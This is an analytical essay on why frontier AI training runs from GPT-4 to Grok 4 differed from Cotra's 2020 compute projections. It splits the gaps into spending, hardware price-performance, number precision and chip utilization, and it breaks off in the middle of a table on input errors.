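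Purchase prices suggest a smaller improvement. In 2022 Cotra estimated that the A100 offered two to three times the V100's computing power per dollar, and based on Epoch AI's prices, the H100 offered about 1.3 to 1.5 times the A100's. Multiplying these gives a factor of 2.5 to 4.6, or 0.40 to 0.66 OOM. Buyers of H100s paid Nvidia a high price during a shortage, while the $2 rental price comes from a competitive market two years later. By either measure, 16-bit chips improved at close to the projected rate.

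Cotra's baseline uses the V100's peak speed, which the chip reaches only with its 16-bit matrix units. The baseline therefore already includes the eightfold gain from moving 32-bit work to 16-bit matrix units, and counting that gain as progress after 2020 would be a mistake.

It is less clear how much to add for 8-bit training. Denain and Wu's 8-bit peak is only about 1.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed. It is almost exactly twice the 16-bit speed of the slower PCIe version of the H100, so they may have mixed figures from two versions of the chip. The version used in large training clusters has an 8-bit peak twice its 16-bit peak.

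Real runs speed up less than peak throughput does, because some of the work stays at higher precision. If 15 percent of a run's time went on operations that had to stay at 16 bits, the other 85 percent would take half as long, and the whole run would be 1.7 times as fast, a gain of 0.24 OOM.

The figures for Grok 4 don't show which number format xAI used. They imply 57 percent utilization if training ran at 16 bits, or 29 percent if it ran at 8 bits. Dividing the FLOP count by chip-hours gives only the average speed per chip, which either a faster format or higher utilization could raise.

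The projection may also include some of the gain from 8-bit training, since Cotra expected a factor of about two from it but didn't say how much would come by 2025. If she expected the whole factor by then, her projected fourfold increase included only a doubling from everything else, and 16-bit hardware improved much more than she expected. If she expected none of it by 2025, the hardware roughly matched her forecast and any 8-bit gain came early. Which assumption we use shifts up to 0.30 OOM between better chips and lower precision but doesn't change the total.

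In either case, the comparison should count the switch as a single step. A developer who moved from 16 to 8 bits during a five-year period would add 15 percent a year to the measured trend. Underlying growth of 32 percent would then look like 52 percent, and extending that rate over the next five years would count the same switch again. Moving to 4 bits could provide one more step, but few bits would remain to remove after that.

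### Whether training in fewer bits works

Rounding every number to a few bits introduces errors that can build up over a long training run. If a model trained in 8 or 4 bits came out much worse, the extra operations would be worth less than they appear.

By 2025, Nvidia described 8-bit training as widely adopted and used it as the baseline for testing 4-bit training. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), its researchers trained the same 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in 4 bits and once in 8. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 1 percent of the 8-bit model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. On a difficult test of general knowledge, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model scored 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model did better on grade-school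 mathematics and worse on programming, though the researchers suspect that noise in one programming test explains part of that gap.

A format with so few values works only with extra techniques. Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which adjusts the format's small range to fit that group and raises storage to about 4.5 bits per number. The software rounds certain values up or down at random, with probabilities that make the errors average out. The researchers also kept 16 percent of the main layers in 16 bits, because training failed when every layer used 4 bits.

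In a newer paper, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit training with 16-bit training. They combined the best features of several 4-bit methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. Final training loss was within 0.81 percent of the 16-bit result for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and within 1.2 percent for an ordinary model with 8 billion. About 15 percent of the layers had to stay in 16 bits. With every layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens.

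Together, the two studies offer weak evidence that 8-bit training is not much worse than 16-bit training. Agrusa and colleagues also tested Nvidia's 2025 method for 4-bit training, which finished about 1.2 to 1.4 percent behind 16-bit training. In Nvidia's own test, it finished about 1.5 percent behind 8-bit training. If 8-bit training were much worse than 16-bit, the 4-bit method should have finished noticeably closer to 8-bit than to 16-bit. But the models and the lengths of the runs differ, so this comparison can't replace a direct test.

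All of these runs used far less compute than the record holders. The 12-billion-parameter run used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/700 as much as Grok 4, and the newer runs used less than a tenth as much as the 12-billion-parameter run. Size could matter, because problems with low precision tend to appear late in training. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Nvidia, which sells 4-bit chips, employed most of the researchers in the two studies.

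The gain in speed is also smaller than the 4-bit format's peak suggests. A GB200 is four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, but with 15 percent of the work left in 16 bits, the overall speedup is at most 2.8 times. For a GB300, which is six times as fast at 4 bits, the maximum is 3.4. This could affect the largest run of 2026, but not Grok 4 if it trained on H100s, which have no 4-bit matrix units.

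### Whether an 8-bit operation counts in full

There are good arguments for giving an 8-bit operation less weight than a 16-bit one. It handles half as many bits, so Epoch AI's bit-operations series gives it half the weight. Another approach is to discount it by the quality lost to rounding. Agrusa and colleagues describe earlier work, Quartet, that relates rounding errors to how efficiently a model uses its parameters and training data. On that view, low-precision training is like 16-bit training with a somewhat smaller model or less data.

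Cotra listed 8-bit arithmetic among the ways a dollar would buy more computation, so a comparison with her projections should count each 8-bit operation in full, as Epoch AI's compute estimates do. If each counted as half, and xAI had trained Grok 4 entirely in 8 bits, the run's total would drop from 5.0 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, moving it from above the 2025 projection to below it.

Any loss of quality from lower precision should be counted in effective compute, along with improvements in algorithms. The evidence so far suggests a small loss at 8 bits and a somewhat larger one at 4.

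### Peak and achieved FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a best value of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, about ten times Cotra's forecast of 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that hardware exceeded her forecast two years early.

The 4.2 × 10¹⁸ figure belongs to a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, and comes from this calculation:

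FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × seconds in two years / purchase price

The card's 32-bit peak is 6.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and two years contain 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the result implies a price of about $920. The result assumes that the card runs at full speed throughout, and it leaves out the cost of electricity, the server and the network. Epoch AI warns that some chips with good price-performance have connections too slow or hardware too unreliable for large clusters.

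Cotra's figure counts the operations a training run actually performs, and her starting value is based on chips running at about a third of peak speed. Applying the same fraction to the gaming card lowers its figure to 1.4 × 10¹⁸, before including any of the missing costs.

The H100, which developers do use in large clusters, delivers 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar by the same two-year method, at 16 bits and a purchase price of $26,000. At 40 percent utilization and a rental price of $2 an hour, it delivers 7.1 × 10¹⁷, which is 0.53 OOM less. Most of that difference comes from utilization, and the rest from the rental price, which is about a third higher than the purchase price spread over two years.

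Peak figures would also have been misleading in 2020. At $1 an hour, a V100 running at its peak 16-bit speed performs 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. By that measure, 2020 hardware had already passed Cotra's projection for 2025.

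## Measuring utilization

That H100 calculation assumes 40 percent utilization, but reported values vary by developer from 11 percent to more than 50 percent. On the same chip at the same rent, FLOP per dollar differs by about 0.7 OOM across that range.

### What the percentage counts

Developers usually report model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model made popular. It counts only the operations that the model's design requires, roughly six per active parameter per token:

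MFU = tokens per second per chip × 6 × active parameters / peak FLOP/s

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, but for a large model these may not fit in memory. The software can discard them and recalculate them when needed, which requires a second forward pass.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) measures that overhead for a model of GPT-3's size on 64 A100s. A training step took 18.1 seconds when the software repeated the whole forward pass, and 13.8 seconds when it repeated only the operations that need the least compute and divided the work better among the chips. MFU was 51 percent with the faster method, and the step times imply 39 percent with the slower one. HFU was 53 percent with the faster method and would have been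 about 52 percent with the slower one, because the chips ran operations at nearly the same rate, but a quarter of the slower method's operations were repeats.

The compute estimates in this comparison leave out repeated operations, so MFU is the right measure for FLOP per dollar. It is easy to confuse with measures that count those operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training job whose FLOP formula left out the repeated forward pass, which the chips' own counters would have included. A chip that is waiting for data from memory can also look busy while its MFU is low.

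Neither measure counts the time when training is stopped. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accounts for this time with "goodput", the share of a run's duration spent on steps that end up in the final model. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, on 6,144 GB300s. MFU was 21 percent when training ran smoothly and 18 percent on average, including slow periods after restarts. Goodput was 77 percent. A developer pays for the chips whether or not they are training, so FLOP per dollar should be calculated with a utilization of 18 percent times 77 percent, or 13.9 percent. Using 21 percent would overstate FLOP per dollar by 0.18 OOM.

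### From tokens per second to a percentage

NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that 1,024 H100s trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,412 tokens per second per chip, using 8-bit arithmetic. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so each chip performed

1,412 × 6 × 37 × 10⁹ = 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

That is 32 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. NVIDIA reports a higher figure, 3.68 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or 37 percent, probably because it includes attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. The factor of six omits attention. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for it that grows with text length. For the GPT-3-sized model above, this term adds less than 3 percent.

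The choice of peak matters more. The same 3.68 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is only 19 percent of the H100's 8-bit peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) divides by the peak for whatever precision the run used, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always divides by the 16-bit peak. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit precision and gets a 20 percent speedup would report a large drop in utilization under the first convention and a rise under the second.

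### Where the rest of the speed goes

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips have to exchange results and often wait for each other. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse. Every expert must be in memory even though each token uses only a few, and the software has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts. According to NVIDIA, this traffic can take up to 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time if it isn't optimized.

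The experts are also small, and chips multiply small matrices less efficiently than big ones. Matrix multiplication takes about 70 percent of the execution time for Llama 3's largest model, which has no experts, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. The rest goes to sorting tokens, launching calculations and other work that adds few useful operations. If many tokens go to the same expert, the chips holding the others sit idle. NVIDIA forced an even distribution of tokens in its benchmarks, so its figures exclude this idle time.

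Adding chips need not slow each chip much. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) scaled training from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles on the Aurora supercomputer and kept about 90 percent of the speed per tile, a loss of 0.05 orders of magnitude.

More chips also mean more failures. Beam's pretraining run restarted 103 times in about three weeks, or roughly every five hours. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step and another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of normal speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. Reflection AI held its fixes for a planned relaunch near the end, and goodput rose from 73 to 92 percent.

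Reinforcement learning probably lowers utilization the most. When a model writes its attempts at a task, it produces one token at a time, and the chips have to read its parameters from memory at every step, so memory speed limits them more than arithmetic speed. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks of reinforcement learning, which took more than twice the chip-hours of pretraining. For every chip that trained the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated text.

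Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it. If Reflection AI trained once on each token the model generated, the average chip in the reinforcement learning stage did 21 to 27 percent as much useful arithmetic as a training chip. If the training chips reached 13.7 percent MFU, as they did in an earlier stage with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the whole stage would average 3 to 4 percent, and pretraining and reinforcement learning together would average 6 to 7 percent. These figures are rough because discarded attempts would change them. By this estimate, a run with this much reinforcement learning would get about half as many FLOP per dollar as its pretraining alone, a loss of 0.3 OOM.

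### Reported values

The last column compares each value with the one third of 16-bit peak that Cotra assumed for 2020.

| Run or benchmark | Chip | Arithmetic | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak | Against one third (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-sized model, full recomputation (benchmark, 2022) | A100 | 16-bit | 39% | – | +0.07 |
| GPT-3-sized model, selective recomputation (benchmark, 2022) | A100 | 16-bit | 51% | – | +0.19 |
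| 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 chips (benchmark, 2022) | A100 | 16-bit | 54% | – | +0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 (training run, 2024) | H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% | – | +0.06 to +0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B (benchmark, 2026) | H100 | 16-bit | 32% | – | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (benchmark, 2026) | H100 | 8-bit | 37% | 19% | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (benchmark, 2026) | GB200 | 16-bit | 34% | – | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (benchmark, 2026) | GB200 | 8-bit | 42% | 21% | +0.10 |
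| DeepSeek-V3 (benchmark, 2026) | GB300 | 8-bit | 49% | 25% | +0.17 |
| Beam, average during pretraining (2026) | GB300 | 16-bit | 18% | – | −0.27 |
| xAI's chips, internal memo | Not stated | Not stated | 11%, if 16-bit | – | −0.48 |

The Llama 3.1 range comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), which quotes Meta. The DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 percentages are NVIDIA's measured speeds divided by each chip's peak. Reflection AI divides by a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Using the GB300's peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ instead would lower Beam's average to 16 percent.

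Benchmarks are short tests run by specialists, without crashes and often in ideal conditions, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to typical utilization. Utilization varies more in real training runs. A GB300 has 2.5 times the peak 16-bit performance of an H100, but at 18 percent utilization it does about as much useful work per second as an H100 at 40 percent. Beam was Reflection AI's first open model, and a more experienced developer might achieve much higher utilization on the same chips.

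The xAI figure comes from The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* and covers a fleet of around 500,000 GPUs. An average over everything a company runs can't be used to estimate utilization in its largest training run, which probably gets the best chips and the most attention from engineers.

### The contribution since 2020

Llama 3.1, a very large run on H100s, is the best match for the record runs of 2024 and 2025. Its utilization of 38 to 43 percent adds 0.06 to 0.11 OOM to FLOP per dollar compared with the one third Cotra assumed. The 50 percent in her 2022 revision would add 0.18 OOM, but no H100 value in the table is that high.

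This is small compared with the 0.67 OOM rise in 16-bit price-performance from the V100 to the H100. But the chips exceeded Cotra's projection by only 0.07 to 0.24 OOM. Utilization can therefore matter about as much to the gap as better chips do, even though it accounts for far less of the growth since 2020.

The projection may also include some gain in utilization, because part of the threefold improvement Cotra expected from moving data more efficiently could take the form of higher utilization. The full improvement can't, because tripling utilization would raise it from one third to 100 percent.

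Utilization is harder to compare with the precision factor because the two overlap. On a GB200, switching DeepSeek-V3 from 16 to 8 bits doubled the peak speed but raised the actual speed by only 22 percent, from 8.57 × 10¹⁴ to 1.05 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If utilization is measured against the peak for each format, precision contributed +0.30 OOM and utilization −0.21, for a total of +0.09. If it is measured against the 16-bit peak throughout, the whole 0.09 counts as higher utilization. Either method works as long as both terms use the same peak. Adding 0.30 for 8-bit arithmetic to a utilization measured against the 16-bit peak would count the faster format twice.

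In practice, switching to 8 bits may therefore speed up training no more than the rise in utilization does. NVIDIA reports nearly the same speedup, 23 percent, for Qwen3-235B on a GB200. But that model and the previous one are both mixture-of-experts models, which spend much of their time on work that 8-bit numbers don't speed up, so a model without experts should gain more.

### Dividing compute by chip-seconds

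For a run with separate estimates of compute and chip-hours, dividing one by the other tests whether they fit together:

average speed per chip = training compute / (chip-hours × 3600)

This average includes crashes and restarts, so it should come out below the MFU that a developer reports for smooth running.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Average FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
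| Beam, pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 million (GB300) | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 14% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 185 million (H100) | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 246 million (H100) | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 57% |

For Beam, the compute comes from the factor of six and 23.8 trillion tokens. The chip-hours exclude 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work. The resulting utilization matches the 13.9 percent from MFU and goodput, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

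GPT-4.5's implied utilization also looks plausible at the midpoint of Epoch AI's chip-hour estimates, though it would be 68 percent at the low end for chips and days and 15 percent at the high end. The earlier compute estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have implied just under 10 percent, so it was probably too low. This check works only if the compute estimate wasn't derived from the chip-hours.

Grok 4's 57 percent is higher than any value in the table of reported figures, including the benchmarks. Any result well above half of the 16-bit peak suggests 8-bit arithmetic or a wrong estimate, but 8-bit arithmetic alone might not explain this one. If xAI had matched Meta's 38 to 43 percent in 16 bits and then gained the 22 percent that NVIDIA measured for the switch to 8 bits, it would have reached 46 to 52 percent. A long stretch of reinforcement learning would have lowered the average further.

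If utilization was closer to 40 percent, the estimate of either compute or chip-hours has to change. If the chip-hours are right, Grok 4 used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Cotra projected for 2025. If the compute is right, training took about 350 million H100-hours and cost around $590 million in 2020 dollars instead of $420 million. Either correction lowers FLOP per dollar by 0.15 OOM, from 1.2 × 10¹⁸ to about 8.4 × 10¹⁷, which is still roughly twice the projection.

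## Calculating the split

Each split compares a training run's compute and cost with Cotra's figures for the same date. Like hers, the costs use rental prices and 2020 dollars. Rounding can make the sum of the parts differ from the total by 0.01 OOM.

### GPT-4 against 2022 and 2023

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and renting the hardware would have cost about $68 million, or one dollar for about every 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For the end of 2022, Cotra projected spending of $150 million at 1.74 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

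spending: log(68 / 150) = −0.34

FLOP per dollar: log(3.1 / 1.74) = +0.25

compute: log(2.1 / 2.6) = −0.09

Each dollar bought 1.8 times as many operations as projected, which nearly made up for the lower spending.

The projection for the end of 2023 was $283 million at 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Relative to that, the same run differs by −0.62 OOM in spending, +0.13 in FLOP per dollar and −0.49 in compute. The whole change from the 2022 comparison comes from a year of projected growth, 0.27 OOM in spending and 0.12 in FLOP per dollar. Dating GPT-4 by its release in March 2023 would turn a near match into a threefold shortfall, with most of the change in spending. The 2022 comparison is the right one because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

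Google's Gemini Ultra is the right training run to use for the end of 2023. If its chips cost as much as equivalent Nvidia chips, and renting costs twice as much as owning, the run cost about $120 million. Spending then contributes −0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) to the gap and FLOP per dollar contributes +0.26, for a total of −0.11. Without doubling the cost to account for renting, the contributions are −0.68 and +0.56.

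The cost of GPT-4 is uncertain too. Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. Applying that range to the rental figure puts GPT-4's spending between 0.87 OOM below the 2022 projection and 0.26 OOM above it. OpenAI probably spent less than Cotra projected for 2022.

### Grok 4 against 2025

Epoch AI's two cost estimates for Grok 4 are both $490 million, or $416 million in 2020 dollars. For 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, that works out to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per 2020 dollar. The projection for 2025 was $1 billion of spending at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

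spending: log(416 / 1000) = −0.38

FLOP per dollar: log(12 / 4) = +0.48

compute: log(5.0 / 4.0) = +0.10

xAI spent 42 percent of what Cotra projected, but each dollar bought three times as many operations, and the run was a quarter larger than projected. Without the inflation adjustment, the parts are −0.31 and +0.41, with the same total.

The table adds GPT-4.5, one of two candidates for the largest run of 2024. The other, Grok 3, has no independent cost estimate.

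| Run | Projection for the end of | Spending (OOM) | FLOP per dollar (OOM) | Compute (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | −0.34 | +0.25 | −0.09 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | −0.38 | +0.26 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2024 | −0.21 | +0.32 | +0.12 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | −0.38 | +0.48 | +0.10 |

Spending is below the projection in every row, and FLOP per dollar is above it. The four rows are not independent evidence, however, because Epoch AI or its collaborators produced all the cost estimates, and a shared error would affect them all. If every run had cost twice the estimate, the spending and FLOP-per-dollar parts would be about −0.04 and −0.05 for GPT-4, and +0.10 and +0.02 for GPT-4.5. Only Grok 4 would keep a clear excess in FLOP per dollar, at +0.18, with spending at −0.08.

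Astral Codex Ten judged Cotra close on the growth rates of both spending and FLOP per dollar. Her projected levels for 2025 were off by a factor of 2.4 for spending and 3.0 for FLOP per dollar, in opposite directions.

The gaps also depend on which month Cotra's 2025 figures refer to. If they refer to January, the projection rises to $1.41 billion at 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar by the end of the year. Grok 4's spending gap is then −0.53 OOM and its FLOP-per-dollar gap is +0.36 OOM, so its compute falls 0.17 OOM short of the projection instead of exceeding it by 0.10 OOM. In both cases, spending is below the projection and FLOP per dollar is above it.

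Cotra's 2022 correction fits Grok 4's training run no better than her original forecast. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she raised the 2020 starting point and kept the growth rate, which she understood had "roughly held". This gives 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for 2025. Grok 4 is 0.50 OOM below that value and almost exactly as far above the original one. She raised the starting point partly because big companies pay less than the rental price, but Grok 4's estimated cost is the same whether xAI owned the hardware or rented it.

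### Chips, precision and utilization

Grok 4's +0.48 can be divided further by comparing the inputs behind its FLOP per dollar with those behind Cotra's starting value. That value, 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, matches a V100 running at a third of its peak speed and rented for $1.50 an hour. Grok 4's figure matches an H100 running at 57 percent of its 16-bit peak and rented for $1.69 an hour.

| Change from the 2020 starting value | OOM |
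|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16 bits | +0.90 |
| Price per chip-hour | −0.05 |
| Share of the 16-bit peak achieved | +0.23 |
| **Total growth** | **+1.08** |
| Growth that Cotra projected | −0.60 |
| **Gap** | **+0.48** |

It is unclear which component the projected 0.60 belongs to, because Cotra listed several sources of improvement but didn't say how much each would contribute by 2025. If all of it was cheaper 16-bit computing, which is the simplest assumption, chips account for +0.24 of the gap. The other +0.23 comes from the higher average speed per chip, which could reflect precision, utilization or both.

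Nobody outside xAI can separate precision from utilization using the public figures. If Grok 4 was trained in 16-bit, the whole +0.23 would come from utilization. If it was trained in 8-bit, the peak would be twice as high and utilization would be only 29 percent, so precision would contribute +0.30 and utilization −0.07. Cotra may also have expected the doubling from 8-bit arithmetic to arrive by 2025, in which case only 0.30 OOM of her projected growth would come from the chips. The table gives all four combinations.

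| Projected growth by 2025 | Format xAI used | Chips | Precision | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from chips | 16-bit | +0.24 | 0 | +0.23 |
| All from chips | 8-bit | +0.24 | +0.30 | −0.07 |
| Half from chips, half from 8-bit | 16-bit | +0.54 | −0.30 | +0.23 |
| Half from chips, half from 8-bit | 8-bit | +0.54 | 0 | −0.07 |

The negative precision term in the third row means Cotra expected a gain that xAI didn't use. Chips contribute positively in every combination, but the precision term ranges from −0.30 to +0.30.

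In all four rows, 8-bit arithmetic counts as a full doubling. In NVIDIA's benchmarks on DeepSeek-V3, switching formats gave a speedup of only 22 percent. If xAI got the same speedup and all the projected growth came from chips, precision would contribute +0.09 and utilization +0.15, measured against the 16-bit peak.

The chip term also depends on the V100's price. At $1.00 an hour, the price Cotra later gave, the term falls to +0.07. The 0.18 drop reflects a discrepancy in her starting point and isn't added to another component as progress.

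The 57 percent utilization figure is the most doubtful. If utilization were 40 percent, the FLOP-per-dollar gap would shrink from +0.48 to +0.32, with +0.24 from chips and +0.08 from utilization. Better chips would then account for three quarters of that gap instead of half.

GPT-4's +0.25 is harder to divide. Its A100 chips had no 8-bit floating-point mode, so the precision term should be zero, but there is no separate estimate of the hourly price. The rental cost is just twice the amortized cost. It implies an hourly price of about $1.42 if the chips ran at a third of peak speed, or about $1.70 at 40 percent, both before adjusting for inflation. Any split between chips and utilization would therefore depend on the assumed utilization.

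### Why percentages fail

Spending accounts for −393 percent of Grok 4's compute gap and FLOP per dollar accounts for +493 percent. These shares add up to 100 percent, but they are almost uninformative because each divides a large gap by the small difference between the two.

The percentage shares are also unstable. If Grok 4 had cost the same but used less than 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the spending gap would still be −0.38 OOM, but its share of the total gap would change greatly. At 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the share nearly doubles to −744 percent. At 4.0 × 10²⁶, the total gap is zero, so the shares are undefined. At 3.5 × 10²⁶, spending's share changes sign, to +656 percent.

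Percentages can be confusing even when the gap is larger if the two parts have opposite signs. Against the 2023 projection, spending accounts for 126 percent of GPT-4's shortfall and FLOP per dollar accounts for −26 percent. A reader who sees only the 126 percent might reasonably think it's a mistake.

An alternative is to divide the absolute value of each part by the sum of the absolute values. For Grok 4, this assigns 44 percent of the total movement to spending and 56 percent to FLOP per dollar. These shares stay between 0 and 100 percent and show which forecast missed by more, but they don't explain the net gap, so the signed OOM figures have to appear beside them.

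### Why the order matters in raw FLOP

Grok 4 used 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP more than projected. Reducing spending from the projected $1 billion to the actual $416 million, at the projected FLOP per dollar, would remove 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising FLOP per dollar to its actual level, with spending still at $1 billion, would add 8.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two changes add up to +5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than the actual difference.

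The other −4.7 × 10²⁶ is the interaction term, which is the change in spending multiplied by the change in FLOP per dollar. It is negative because xAI spent $584 million less than projected, so the better rate didn't apply to that money. The interaction is almost five times as large as the whole gap, and changing the factors one at a time just adds it to the effect of whichever factor changes last.

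| Order of change | Spending (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, then FLOP per dollar | −2.3 × 10²⁶ | +3.3 × 10²⁶ | +1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| FLOP per dollar, then spending | −7.0 × 10²⁶ | +8.0 × 10²⁶ | +1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Spending's contribution is three times as large in the second order, because each missing dollar would then have bought three times as many operations. Neither order is more correct, since both forecasts were for the same year and nothing about the run determines which factor should change first.

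Averaging the results from the two orders gives −4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for spending and +5.7 × 10²⁶ for FLOP per dollar. Dividing the gap in proportion to the logarithms gives −3.9 × 10²⁶ and +4.9 × 10²⁶. Neither method depends on which factor is changed first, but their results differ by 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for each factor, so a split in raw FLOP is ambiguous unless the method is stated.

### The tournament's miss was mostly spending

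By contrast, the 2022 forecasting tournament had a much larger error, mostly in spending. The superforecasters' medians for the end of 2024 were $35 million and 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which multiply to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Hadshar pairs these forecasts with Cotra's inputs for 2025. Under that pairing, Grok 4 exceeds the forecast by 1.31 OOM, or about twentyfold. Spending accounts for 1.08 OOM and FLOP per dollar for 0.23. If the $490 million is not adjusted for inflation, spending accounts for 1.15 OOM and FLOP per dollar for 0.16.

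That comparison gives xAI extra time, since Grok 4 came out half a year after the forecast's deadline. GPT-4.5 is a fairer test, because its training probably ended in September 2024. Its training compute, based on $330 million of spending at 6.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, exceeds the forecast by 0.93 OOM. Spending contributes +0.98 OOM and FLOP per dollar −0.04, so the superforecasters were almost exactly right about price-performance but nearly ten times too low on spending.

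Part of the hardware result may be luck, because the tournament question was about the price of a chip's rated speed, not of operations completed in training. Multiplying the superforecasters' figure by Cotra's one-third utilization brings GPT-4.5's FLOP-per-dollar gap to +0.43 OOM and the total gap to +1.41 OOM. Spending still explains about 70 percent of the total gap.

The superforecasters' median 5th and 95th percentiles were $10 million and $70 million for spending, and 3.6 × 10¹⁷ and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for FLOP per dollar. GPT-4.5's estimated cost is almost five times the 95th percentile for spending, while its FLOP per dollar falls within the forecast range.

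Hadshar suggests that the forecasters may have overlooked unreleased models, which the question included. At the top of Cotra's range, unreleased runs were eight times larger than released ones, and eight times $35 million is $280 million. GPT-4.5 probably cost more than that, so overlooking unreleased models wouldn't fully explain the miss.

### A conditional split for 2026

The split for 2026 has to start from the Colossus 2 ceiling of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP because there is no compute estimate for a run larger than Grok 4. That ceiling assumes 1.1 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, or 2.64 billion chip-hours. At $2 per H100-hour, or $1.69 in 2020 dollars, the run would cost about $4.5 billion in 2020 dollars. Cotra projected spending of $1.41 billion at 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

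| Largest run of 2026 | Price per H100-hour | Cost in 2020 dollars | Spending (OOM) | FLOP per dollar (OOM) | Compute (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still Grok 4 | $1.99 | $0.42 billion | −0.53 | +0.36 | −0.17 |
| A run at Cotra's projected spending | $2.00 | $1.41 billion | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Colossus 2 ceiling | $1.50 | $3.4 billion | +0.38 | +0.33 | +0.70 |
| Colossus 2 ceiling | $2.00 | $4.5 billion | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
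| Colossus 2 ceiling | $3.00 | $6.7 billion | +0.68 | +0.02 | +0.70 |

The $1.50 and $3.00 prices are the ends of the range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5. At $2, spending accounts for 71 percent of the gap at the ceiling. The split can be expressed in percentages because the spending and price-performance parts are both positive.

Spending would overtake the projection at 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP (second row), about 2.4 times the training compute of Grok 4. A run of that size would take about 350,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, less than a third of the capacity of Colossus 2. A developer could therefore have passed Cotra's 2026 spending figure with only part of one site, but no public estimate shows that anyone did.

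An H100 price may be too high for Colossus 2, because newer chips do the same work for less money. At purchase prices, a GB200 offers 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100. If rental prices differ by the same ratio, one H100-equivalent hour costs $1.14 instead of $2. The ceiling would then split into +0.25 for spending and +0.45 for FLOP per dollar, making FLOP per dollar the larger part instead of spending. At the ceiling, knowing the chip's type and price would therefore matter as much as knowing the size of the run.

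### Tracing errors in the inputs

How an error affects the split depends on where the estimates came from. When both compute and cost come from chip-hours, the formulas are

C = chip-hours × 3600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

S = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Chip-hours appear in both lines, so they cancel when C is divided by S. Utilization appears only in the compute line, and price appears only in the cost line. The next table shows the effect of overestimating one input by 0.10 OOM, or about 26 percent. Its last two rows apply when the compute estimate comes from separate evidence, such as a model's parameters and training data.

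| Source of compute | Overestimated input | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Compute |
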